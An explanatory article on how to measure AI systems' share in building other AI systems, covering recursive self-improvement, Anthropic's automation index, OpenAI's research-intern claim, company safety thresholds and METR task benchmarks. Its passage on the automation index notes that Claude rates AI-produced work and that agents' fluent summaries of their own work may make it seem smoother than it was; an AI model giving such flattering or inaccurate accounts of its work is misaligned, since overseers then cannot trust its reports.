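# Measuring the progress of AI systems that help build other AI systems

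## What has to be measured when AI helps build AI

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the work of AI research and development. The companies that train the most capable ("frontier") models have given a growing share of this work to AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that can run commands and work on a task over many steps. According to the *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026, these agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

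This arrangement forms a development loop, in which more capable AI can do more of the research and the research can produce more capable AI. It matters how far companies have gone round this loop because, as AISI points out, AI development could speed up faster than people can measure what models can do and test safeguards. Some companies' policies also call for stronger safeguards once automation or acceleration passes a stated level. But "how far" can mean several things, and a company can be far along in one sense while little has changed in another.

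### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is built around a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a program adjusts these numbers until the network predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous collection of documents. AI systems now supply some of the training data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how this works for mathematics. A model writes many problems with answers, a check discards the answers that fail, and the rest become training data for later models. The method suits mathematics and code better than most subjects because their answers are easier to check than to find.

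The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, each attempt is scored, and training makes the patterns behind high-scoring attempts more likely. When software can check the answers, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits this method with a number of the past year's gains, particularly in coding and mathematics.

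Much of the daily work happens around these two stages. Researchers run small experiments to find out whether a change in the data, the network's design or the training method is worth testing at full scale. They also evaluate the resulting models for capability and safety. Engineers maintain the infrastructure: the clusters of chips, the software that assigns jobs to them, and the low-level routines, called kernels, that do the arithmetic. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from February 2026, treats much of this work as software engineering. If that is right, it would help explain why coding agents have spread through the whole process.

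*When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives examples from several of these areas. In infrastructure, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer assigned Claude the incident and gave it access to the cluster. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix, which Anthropic counts as two to three days of normal work. For experiments with a fixed goal, the company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training.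 Claude models also serve as graders, for instance to determine what fraction of coding sessions succeeded.

What people keep, on this account, is judgment: which problems matter, which results to trust, and when an approach is a dead end.

### Recursive self-improvement, broad and strict

The idea of a loop in which AI improves AI goes back to the mathematician Irving John Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

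The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made it popular. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) quotes a 2008 post in which recursion means giving an AI the problem of redesigning its own cognitive algorithms. Usage has since loosened considerably. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam finds people applying the phrase to everything from a human researcher's productivity gain to a machine improving itself beyond human comprehension.

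Recursive self-improvement, in the broad sense, is any loop in which AI helps make better AI. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) uses this sense when it reports that the process may already be under way, although humans remain in the loop. In the strict sense, the loop runs without any human work. AISI and Anthropic both reserve the term for this case, and Anthropic adds that "we are not there yet". People who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun, because they define it differently.

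Even self-improvement in the strict sense might not lead to the explosion Good predicted. A machine that can design a better machine produces an explosion only if further improvements are at least as easy to make as earlier ones, and they may not be. Naam expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive at some point but doubts that it will run away without a major conceptual breakthrough. Whether people are still involved is therefore a separate question from how much each improvement helps produce the next.

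### Six quantities that are easy to confuse

The table gives the quantities that people tend to run together when they say that AI is "speeding up AI". The readings are invented.

| Quantity | Definition | Example of a reading |
|---|---|---|
| Capability on a test | How well a model does on a fixed set of tasks | 90% of the tasks solved |
| Automation share | The fraction of a defined body of work that AI does | 70% of new code |
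| Uplift | How many times faster a person or team completes given work with AI than without it | 2 times |
| Acceleration | The current rate of capability progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period | 1.5 times the rate of 2022–2023 |
| AI-attributable acceleration | The part of the acceleration that would vanish if AI did not help with the research | a third of the increase |
| Feedback strength | How much further improvement one unit of improvement causes in the next round; at one or above, the loop sustains itself | 0.2 |

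A model can get the top score on a coding test and still do almost none of a company's research, perhaps because the company doesn't trust it with the main codebase, or because the research consists of longer and vaguer tasks than the test. Naam illustrates the second reason with two figures. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Mythos Preview succeeds 80% of the time at coding tasks that take people three hours. On OpenAI's internal research tasks, the company's models succeeded 80% of the time without help when the tasks were about 15 minutes long. The tasks differ, as Naam acknowledges, and so do the models, so the twelvefold gap is rough, but it is still a reason not to treat a test score as the share of real work a model can do.

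A high automation share can go with a low uplift. Suppose an engineer used to spend an hour writing a code change and now spends fifty minutes checking one that an AI wrote. The AI does all of the writing, but the uplift is 1.2. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that human review has become a bottleneck as the volume of code has grown. One should ask what any such share measures, because lines of code, hours of work and research decisions would give very different percentages for the same company in the same month.

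Suppose a research team finishes its experiments twice as fast as before, but each experiment brings half the gain because the easy ideas have gone. The uplift is 2, but the acceleration is 1 because capability improves at the same yearly rate as before. That rate can still be fast. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* relays an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that human-driven research already let a single company get about four times as much out of the same computing power each year. Any acceleration from AI has to be measured against a rate like that.

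Acceleration can have causes other than AI. Suppose a company triples its chips and doubles its research staff while the yearly rise in a capability score goes from 10 points to 20. If the score would have risen 18 points a year without AI's help, progress has accelerated by a factor of 2, but AI accounts for only 2 of the 10 extra points. Dividing the credit is harder when causes multiply each other's effects. Suppose extra chips alone would multiply the original rate by 1.5, AI help alone by 1.33, and the two together by 2. Removing AI help would then eliminate half of the increase, while removing the extra chips would eliminate two thirds. These shares add up to more than 100%, so even if AI caused a large percentage of an acceleration, another cause may also have caused a large percentage.

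The last gap is between a large effect today and a feedback loop that sustains itself. AI might double the pace of progress this year by taking over all of the coding. The next model might code even better but barely raise the pace, because coding would no longer be the bottleneck. With a feedback strength of 0.2, one unit of improvement leads to 0.2 in the next round, then 0.04, then 0.008, and the gains shrink toward zero for a total of 1.25 units. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask more formally whether the returns to software research are above or below one. Naam thinks the present loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

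### How a speed-up thins out

One piece of arithmetic accounts for much of the distance between an impressive result on a task and a modest result overall. Take a project that used to need one unit of time. A fraction p of that time went on work that AI now speeds up s times, so this part takes p/s. The remainder, 1 − p, takes as long as it ever did. The whole project therefore runs faster by a factor of

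1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes half of the work four times as fast (p = 0.5, s = 4), the project takes 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625 of the old time, so it runs 1.6 times as fast. Even if AI did that half instantly, the project would run only twice as fast, because the other half would take as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic applies it to its own organisation when it describes the queue for code review.

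The fraction p is a share of working time before AI arrived. In the example, the accelerated half of the work takes up only 20% of working time afterwards (0.125 of 0.625). Someone who surveys the staff at that point and enters 20% as p will compute an overall speed-up of about 1.2, when the true figure is 1.6. The formula also assumes that the steps follow one another and that the project stays the same, but people tend to do more of whatever has become faster, which changes the project.

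Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (May 2025) reported both how much an AI system sped up one part of AI training and how much total training time fell as a result. The system is a coding agent that improves programs over repeated rounds. Two Gemini models propose changes to a program, the faster model for breadth and the stronger one for depth. Automated evaluators run and score each candidate, a database stores the results, and an evolutionary algorithm picks the programs that go into the next round of prompts. Google DeepMind used the agent on a kernel for multiplying large matrices, an operation that runs constantly while Gemini trains. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the multiplication into smaller pieces, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

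According to the formula, a 1% overall saving means that the kernel had taken up a little over 4% of training time if its running time fell by 23%, or about 5% if "23% faster" means 1.23 times the speed. Eliminating the kernel's running time entirely would have saved no more than that. Google DeepMind also says that optimising kernels now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort, which is an uplift for a few specialists. The 1% is a saving in machine time on one part of the development of one family of models, and neither this saving nor the specialists' uplift measures how fast Google's models improve. Still, this was an instance of the development loop, because AlphaEvolve runs on the same family of models whose training it sped up.

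*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers later used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that monitor a model by reading its internal activity. Starting from a simple design, AlphaEvolve closed about half of the gap in test error between that baseline and the best possible probe. People designed the environment, made a small run, worked out why the results on held-out data lagged behind the score that AlphaEvolve was optimising, launched a larger run and cleared new computing bottlenecks. All of this human work belongs to the 1 − p, the part that stays slow.

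### Why nobody can read the position off directly

Anthropic concedes that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and says that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), an expert workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traces disagreement about how far automation could go to differing assumptions. It also discusses what new evidence could clarify those assumptions, though such evidence is hard to get.

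Outsiders often cannot use the models that matter most for the loop. Anthropic's charts mark a period of "internal access" to Mythos Preview before its release, so staff were already building with a model that nobody outside could buy and test. Even an accurate measurement of the best public model can therefore describe an earlier stage of the loop.

Secrecy also makes this progress hard to measure. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that research will be automated almost entirely out of public view, with no single recognisable event to mark the change. Even invited outsiders cannot pass on everything they see. Salvaggio reports that when METR assessed Anthropic in 2026, the company redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, on the ground that it might help other companies develop similar techniques. That reason is plausible, but such redactions leave readers dependent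 on what a company chooses to release, and Anthropic was then preparing to sell its shares to the public.

Computing power and staff grow at the same time as AI help, and they also speed up research. Anthropic describes large-scale research progress as mostly a function of tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a company can run at once and how quickly it gets results. A company with far more chips than it had two years ago should be improving its models faster even if its researchers wrote all their code without AI. The effects of computing power and AI help are also hard to separate because AI agents and experiments compete for the same chips.

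Nobody observes the same company working without AI. Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI model. Respondents had to imagine their output without AI, and the company believes the true figure was somewhat lower. Sometimes no sensible comparison exists. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of software errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic lists these fixes among the work that would not have happened otherwise, so AI did not save anyone four years. A trial can withhold AI from some engineers on some tasks and measure their uplift fairly well, but it does not show how the company would perform without AI, because those engineers still work with code, data and models that AI helped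 to make.

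## Scales that say how much of the research AI does

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI declared that it had an "automated research intern", and on 17 September Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. The claims are hard to compare because Anthropic's is a percentage of work and OpenAI's is a milestone that a system either meets or misses. Each claim also depends on records that only the company making it holds.

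### The levels that Anthropic borrowed

Anthropic took its scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) attempts to list everything that researchers at a frontier company do. It is modelled on O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American jobs that economists use to track automation. O\*NET itself is too coarse. Its closest match to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". The first task listed for that job, analysing problems and developing solutions involving computer hardware and software, could describe nearly all the work at an AI company.

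Epoch AI's list has more than sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing experiments and systems, building code and datasets, running training and evaluations, analysing results, and communicating. Epoch AI split a task if AI might take over two parts of it at very different times. It divided tasks especially finely where the work needs "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how well AI can do such work. Each task gets a rating from 0 to 5, which Anthropic writes as AL0 to AL5.

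| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | Helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | Work much as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive the work and review all of it |
| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces together |
| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the output |
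| 5, autonomous | Completes the whole task | Little or nothing |

"Leads" is weaker here than in ordinary English. Someone who leads a project usually decides what it is for, but at AL4 a human decides that, makes the request and can reject the result. If an engineer asks Claude to find out why a training job keeps crashing, redirects it once and approves the fix, Claude has led the task. The level is the same whether the engineer spent five minutes supervising or most of an afternoon, so nobody can work out the uplift from an AL4 rating.

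Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective and expects to have missed some tasks. It also warns that future AI systems may make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, so some tasks may disappear. For example, people write memos to summarise their findings for colleagues, but AI systems might share findings in other ways. In that case, a failure to automate memo-writing would not slow progress.

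### From under 1% to 26%

To build its R&D Automation Index, Anthropic reviewed internal work records, including Slack messages, and had its own models rate the work on this scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the results. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, so at least 64% was at AL3. Anthropic found no AL5 work in any area it measured.

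The jump from 1% to 26% in six months may reflect an abrupt change, but the figure is the share of work above a cut-off, which can rise quickly even when AI's role grows gradually. Suppose AI's role in each piece of work could be scored on a continuous version of the scale, that the scores formed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that the rater rounded each score to the nearest level. With an average score of 2.8, about 1% of the work would round to level 4. If the average rose by half a level, to 3.3, the share would be about 25%, and another half level would take it to 84%. The spread in this example is invented, but Anthropic's figures do have most of the work one level below the cut-off. A straight line through the February and August readings is therefore a poor guide to the next one, and so is the 26-fold growth.

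The estimate also depends on what counts as "the work." Slack messages and documents capture only what people write down. They may miss an idea that came up over lunch, a decision not to run an experiment, or a private doubt that stopped someone from trusting a result. Much of the judgment people still supply is of this kind. Agents, by contrast, leave a written trail of nearly everything they do. If the records omit more human work than AI work, 26% is too high an estimate of AI's share.

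AI's share of the research also depends on how tasks are weighted, so readers can't interpret a percentage without knowing the weights. Suppose AI leads 20 of 60 tasks, and those 20 used to take up a tenth of the staff's time. AI's share is a third if all tasks count equally, and 10% if they are weighted by the time they used to take. It is even smaller if they are weighted by the time staff spend on them now, because tasks that AI leads need little human time.

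People may also take on more easy work once AI makes it quick to do. When Anthropic surveyed its engineers and researchers in August 2025, 27% of the work they did with Claude was work that nobody would otherwise have done. They became more productive by spending slightly less time on each kind of task and producing considerably more. Suppose a team does 100 tasks a month and AI leads one of them. Small clean-up jobs then come to take almost no effort, so the team asks for 34 more, and AI leads them all. AI now leads 35 of 134 tasks, or 26%, even though people do the other 99 exactly as before. This example is extreme, and the effect probably doesn't explain all of Anthropic's rise. But the company has plenty of capacity for such extra work, since Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August. Anthropic could test for the effect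 by holding the mix of tasks at its February proportions and rating only how AI's role in each kind of task had changed.

Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate work that AI produced and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Claude could also get the ratings wrong without favouring itself. For example, if an engineer corrects an agent's plan in conversation with a colleague and then types a better request, the record shows a high-level request followed by finished work, so an AL3 task looks like AL4. Agents also summarise their own work, and a fluent summary may make the job seem smoother than it was.

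In February the rater labeled less than 1% of the work as AI-led, which is some reassurance that it doesn't apply that label indiscriminately. But this reasoning holds only if the kind of records stayed much the same, and agents presumably wrote a growing share of them over those six months. A better check would be for people to interview the staff behind a random sample of tasks and rate those tasks independently. The outside evaluators Anthropic plans to embed could do this, since they are supposed to have access comparable to that of employees, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

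### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks "under human direction", even ones that would occupy a skilled researcher for a few days. In autumn 2025, OpenAI set itself the goal of reaching this level by September 2026, and it declared the goal met based on its own measurements.

The definition is broad. Someone must first turn a question into a well-defined task, which is often a large part of research. "Under human direction" allows any amount of steering. The definition also sets no success rate, so a system that completes a third of such tasks and one that completes nearly all of them might both qualify.

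Much of OpenAI's evidence concerns how heavily its researchers use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher, ranked by agent use, used models worth more than $600 a day at the prices outside customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, while before June their total running time was less than the staff's working time. These figures measure input, so an agent that runs all night without finding anything raises them as much as one that finds something. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though OpenAI points out that its computing power grew significantly over the same period.

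Changes in how researchers get help may be more informative. Researchers at OpenAI now post less often in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and the company knows of no other human-run channel that has picked up the questions. Several teams that held office hours for people with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. Researchers now seem to ask agents for help with many problems they used to take to colleagues. It would be difficult to produce this change in how the work gets done just by running more agents.

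OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's six categories. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January. By August every category had grown, and technical help and the monitoring of runs had grown notably, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output. This agrees with the company's statement that people still set the priorities. However, OpenAI measured output in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, which understates planning because a decision to abandon a month of experiments may take one sentence, while the experiments took thousands of lines.

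The success rates on real tasks come closest to the definition. An AI classifier judged whether agents had done what researchers asked, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would have taken a person. Success generally rose between January and July in several groups. But over the last six months, a human intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the 4 to 8 hour group. OpenAI adds that agents need more steering on more complex tasks, so the tasks in the definition, which take a few days, presumably need at least as much.

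When OpenAI's agents succeed at a day's work, somebody has usually stepped in along the way. This is consistent with the claim to have an intern, since the definition allows for direction. The success rates probably overstate the agents' ability, because OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome it could not determine, and those are often the vague ones. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and probably keep those they expect an agent to botch. As their trust grows, they may delegate harder tasks of the same length, so the agents could improve considerably without much change in the success rate.

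### Naam's fifteen minutes

Naam's time horizon of about 15 minutes at an 80% success rate comes from the same OpenAI data. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a person. Naam counts a task as a success only if the agent completed it without intervention. By this measure, OpenAI's models succeeded at 86% of the tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and the July results were similar to the seven-month average.

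Naam compares this figure with METR's three hours and with two longer estimates. Epoch AI's rule of thumb for converting its capability index into METR's time horizons implies that GPT-5.6 Sol should manage coding tasks of about four hours at the same success rate. *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a scenario, predicted that frontier systems would reach about 11 hours by July 2026. These two estimates are 16 and 44 times as long as his figure, and he concludes that real research at OpenAI is at least ten times as hard as the benchmarks and forecasts suggest.

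The main weakness is that any intervention counts as a failure. Nobody can intervene during a METR test, but at OpenAI a researcher is watching, or at least checks back, and may step in because the agent is slow or because the researcher has thought of something better to ask for. Some of those agents would have finished unaided. The 15-minute figure may therefore reflect how long researchers are willing to leave agents alone more than how long agents can work alone. Excluding tasks with uncertain outcomes raises the figure, but unnecessary interventions probably lower it by more for long tasks, where there is more time for someone to step in.

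OpenAI's report of rising success and Naam's finding that July was no better than average can both be right. People may step in as often as they did in January but rescue more of the tasks when they do, or they may be giving the agent harder tasks. OpenAI could find out by picking a random sample of delegated tasks and asking researchers not to touch them until the agent has finished.

### Who chooses the questions

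OpenAI's next milestone is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), it would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input, so it would do a different kind of work from the intern, as well as longer tasks.

*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the research institute RAND, introduces a taxonomy for activity that bears on self-improvement. According to the paper, several companies report that AI writes most of their new code, but no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. The paper also names three things that the industry does not systematically report: the automation share, the computing power used for experiments directed by AI, and the extent to which better models result from AI's ideas. Anthropic has tried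 to measure its own automation share with its index. Outsiders would learn more about the development loop from knowing where ideas originate, but this is probably the hardest of the three to establish, because many contributors have usually shaped an idea by the time it succeeds. CSET had already complained that evidence on research automation depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

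*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 preprint by researchers in China, proposes a scale based on who controls the development loop. The preprint has not been peer reviewed. The scale has five levels, and people still lead most of the development at the lower ones, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* A paper on robot skills, *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), describes what appears to be the same scale and attributes it to Duan and colleagues. In that description, the levels run from executing improvements to improving the improvement process itself.

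The robot paper also shows how a fairly modest system can rank quite high. Its loop improves skills stored outside the AI model, which stays frozen, yet the paper places the loop at the first three of the five levels. A loop can rank higher on this scale by covering more steps of the improvement cycle, even if it works on one small component and the gains are slight, whereas a company's automation share could not rise that way.

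Naam's scale has five steps, which he calls types. Type 1 is a gain in human researchers' productivity. AI becomes more autonomous through Types 2 to 4, but each round of improvement is harder than the last. Type 5 is a runaway loop with accelerating returns. He sees real progress on the first two types and no clear evidence yet for the third. His top step is not equivalent to the top of the Chinese scale, because AI could control the whole improvement process without producing accelerating returns.

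### The lines in company policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety policy with warning thresholds for AI research. The companies revise these policies from time to time, so the wording given below is specific to the edition named.

The October 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set a threshold of two years of progress in one year, judged against the pace from early 2018 to early 2024. It measured progress in effective training compute, which combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in training efficiency. Anthropic roughly estimated that this figure grew about 35-fold a year for the world's most capable model over that period. Two years of such growth is 35 × 35, so the threshold was a rise of roughly 1,000-fold within one year. The policy calls this "dramatic acceleration". Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards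 Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR believes Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had two levels for self-improvement. A model was "High" if its effect equalled giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to how those researchers worked in 2024. It was "Critical" if it was a research agent of superhuman ability, or if it led to a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, with that pace kept up for several months.

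The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set separate levels for acceleration and automation. The company would reach the acceleration level if AI had helped speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. It would reach the automation level if AI could fully replace any team at Google that works on improving AI, at about the same total cost.

Google DeepMind put no number on "substantially", so it can decide later what counts. Anthropic's number is more precise, but effective compute also grows when companies buy more chips. Heavy spending could therefore bring the industry partway to Anthropic's threshold even if AI contributed nothing to the research.

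### One system on every scale

A hypothetical company has an AI system that writes, tests and repairs all of its research code at people's request and never needs correction. People choose the problems, design the experiments and decide what the results mean. Before the company adopted the system, coding took half of its researchers' time.

On Epoch AI's rubric, the hypothetical system gets a 5 for the coding tasks, because they involve almost no human work, and a 0 for choosing what to work on. Anthropic's description of AL5 is more demanding. As Mint relays it, the AI has to identify the problem and work out what needs doing, then develop, test and deploy the solution. The hypothetical system never identifies the problem, so it reaches only AL4 by that description, even in coding. The share of work at AL4 is 50% if tasks are weighted by the time they took before AI, but close to zero if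 they are weighted by the time staff spend on them now, because staff spend almost no time on coding.

The policy thresholds concern the speed of progress. By the formula for a partial speed-up, removing the half of working time spent on coding makes research at most twice as fast. If progress would otherwise have continued at its 2018 to 2024 rate, and faster research turned fully into faster progress, that maximum would put the company exactly at Anthropic's threshold. If coding had taken 40% of the time, the limit would be 1.67 times the old rate, which is below the threshold. Coding would have had to take 80% of the time for the same system to reach the fivefold speed in OpenAI's "Critical" test.

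| Scale | Where the system stands | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's ratings | 5 for coding, 0 for choosing directions | How much human work each task still needs |
| Anthropic's index | From near zero to 50% at AL4 | The weights |
| OpenAI's research intern | Probably qualifies | Whether writing code for assigned research is enough |
| OpenAI's automated researcher | Does not qualify | Who sets the research questions |
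| Naam's reading of a time horizon | Long for pure coding, short for mixed tasks | How soon a task needs a human decision |
| The five-level map | At or near the bottom | Which steps of the improvement cycle AI controls |
| Anthropic's two years in one | On the line at best | How much of the time coding used to take |
| OpenAI's "High" level | Crossed | Whether the help matches a good research engineer's |
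| Google DeepMind's automation level | Not reached | Whether AI can replace a whole team, including its choices |

Now suppose a system has the opposite abilities. It writes no code but chooses experiments so well that each one brings twice the gain. Choosing experiments takes few working hours and few tokens, so Anthropic's index might rise by only a few points, and OpenAI's chart of agent output would show little more than a small amount of planning. Yet the company's progress could double, which would also bring it to Anthropic's line.

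## Task tests of AI research skill and where they stop working

Researchers at AI companies choose which work to give an agent and when to step in, so records of real use mix the model's ability with its users' habits. In a task test, testers instead give every model the same assignment, leave it alone until it finishes or runs out of time, and score all the results the same way. Most existing data on research automation comes from such tests, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), probably because outsiders can run them on any model they have access to.

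### Building a test

A test needs a task, a limit on time or computing power, human results for comparison, and a scoring method. Three early tests show how much the results depend on these choices.

METR's RE-Bench (2024) has seven open-ended machine-learning tasks, such as making a kernel run faster. METR designed them so that most experts can make progress in eight hours, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. Participants start from working code and try to improve its score. With two hours per task, the best AI agents of 2024 scored about four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. With 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents.

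OpenAI's MLE-bench (2024) consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where data scientists compete to build the most accurate predictive model. It ranks agents against the people who entered, so OpenAI had to collect little new human data. The best agent at the time earned at least a bronze medal in about 17% of the competitions. PaperBench (2025), also from OpenAI, requires agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without the original code. A simple program can't score these reproductions, so OpenAI worked with the papers' authors to divide the job into 8,316 small requirements and had a language model judge each one. The best agent in the initial tests scored 21%, a figure that includes any mistakes the judge made.

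None of these tests requires an agent to decide what is worth researching. Chan and colleagues similarly criticize current tests in general for mostly covering software engineering and leaving out generating and ranking research ideas.

On Anthropic's task of speeding up training code, Claude's speedup rose from about 3-fold to about 52-fold in eleven months. The task has no maximum score, which is an advantage over a pass-or-fail test because results can keep improving as long as the code can get faster. However, the human result of 4-fold comes from at most one working day, so we don't know how far the same person would get in a month.

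The starting point matters even more. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete publicly to train a small language model as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and spring 2026, they cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speed-up, through 82 successive improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) reports that METR had six AI models continue from the 78th improvement. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, as their apparent gains turned out to be noise. The models and budgets differ from those in Anthropic's test, but the gap between 52-fold and 1.5% is hard to explain without the volunteers' two years of work on the NanoGPT code.

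METR used this experiment to find each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only for smaller budgets. METR calculated that people need about 16 hours for each 1% speed-up, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, based on interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by an AI model. The six models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain, partly because most of the contributors' time went into ideas that failed.

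Tests of this kind now feed into system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models. Before the release of Claude Mythos Preview, METR tested whether the model could rediscover five key insights from an unpublished machine-learning project. Mythos Preview found four and Claude Opus 4.6 found two, according to a third-party summary titled *METR*. An experienced research engineer would have needed several days to a week to come up with, test and implement the insights that Mythos Preview found. But the score doesn't reflect that the model judged its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

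For the Claude Opus 5.5 system card in September 2026, METR asked whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR had ten business days of access and used five tasks, including a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun and a test of conceptual argument. It called the evaluation preliminary, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. Testing Opus 5.5 can provide some evidence about future acceleration, but very little about past acceleration, which depended on earlier models and how staff used them.

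### From passes and failures to hours

Comparing a score of 60% on one test with 20% on a harder one requires a common measure of difficulty. METR uses the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the agents, and takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.

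An agent then makes six independent attempts at each task. METR fits a curve to the results that gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

The fit uses the values of H and k that best match the agent's results. H is the 50% time horizon, because the chance of success is one half when t equals H. k determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Plotted against the logarithm of t, the chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve.

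The arithmetic is easier with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In the formula, the odds equal (H/t)^k. If a model has a two-hour horizon and k is 1, its odds halve each time the task length doubles.

| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
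| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This model's 80% horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. The drop is larger when the curve is flatter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that on METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two horizons imply a k of about 0.6, so doubling a task's length cut the model's odds of success by about a third.

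The next table shows how the 50% horizon has grown. The figures up to Opus 4.5 come from the version of the test that METR released in January 2026, and the Opus 4.6 figure comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method in March, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
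|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
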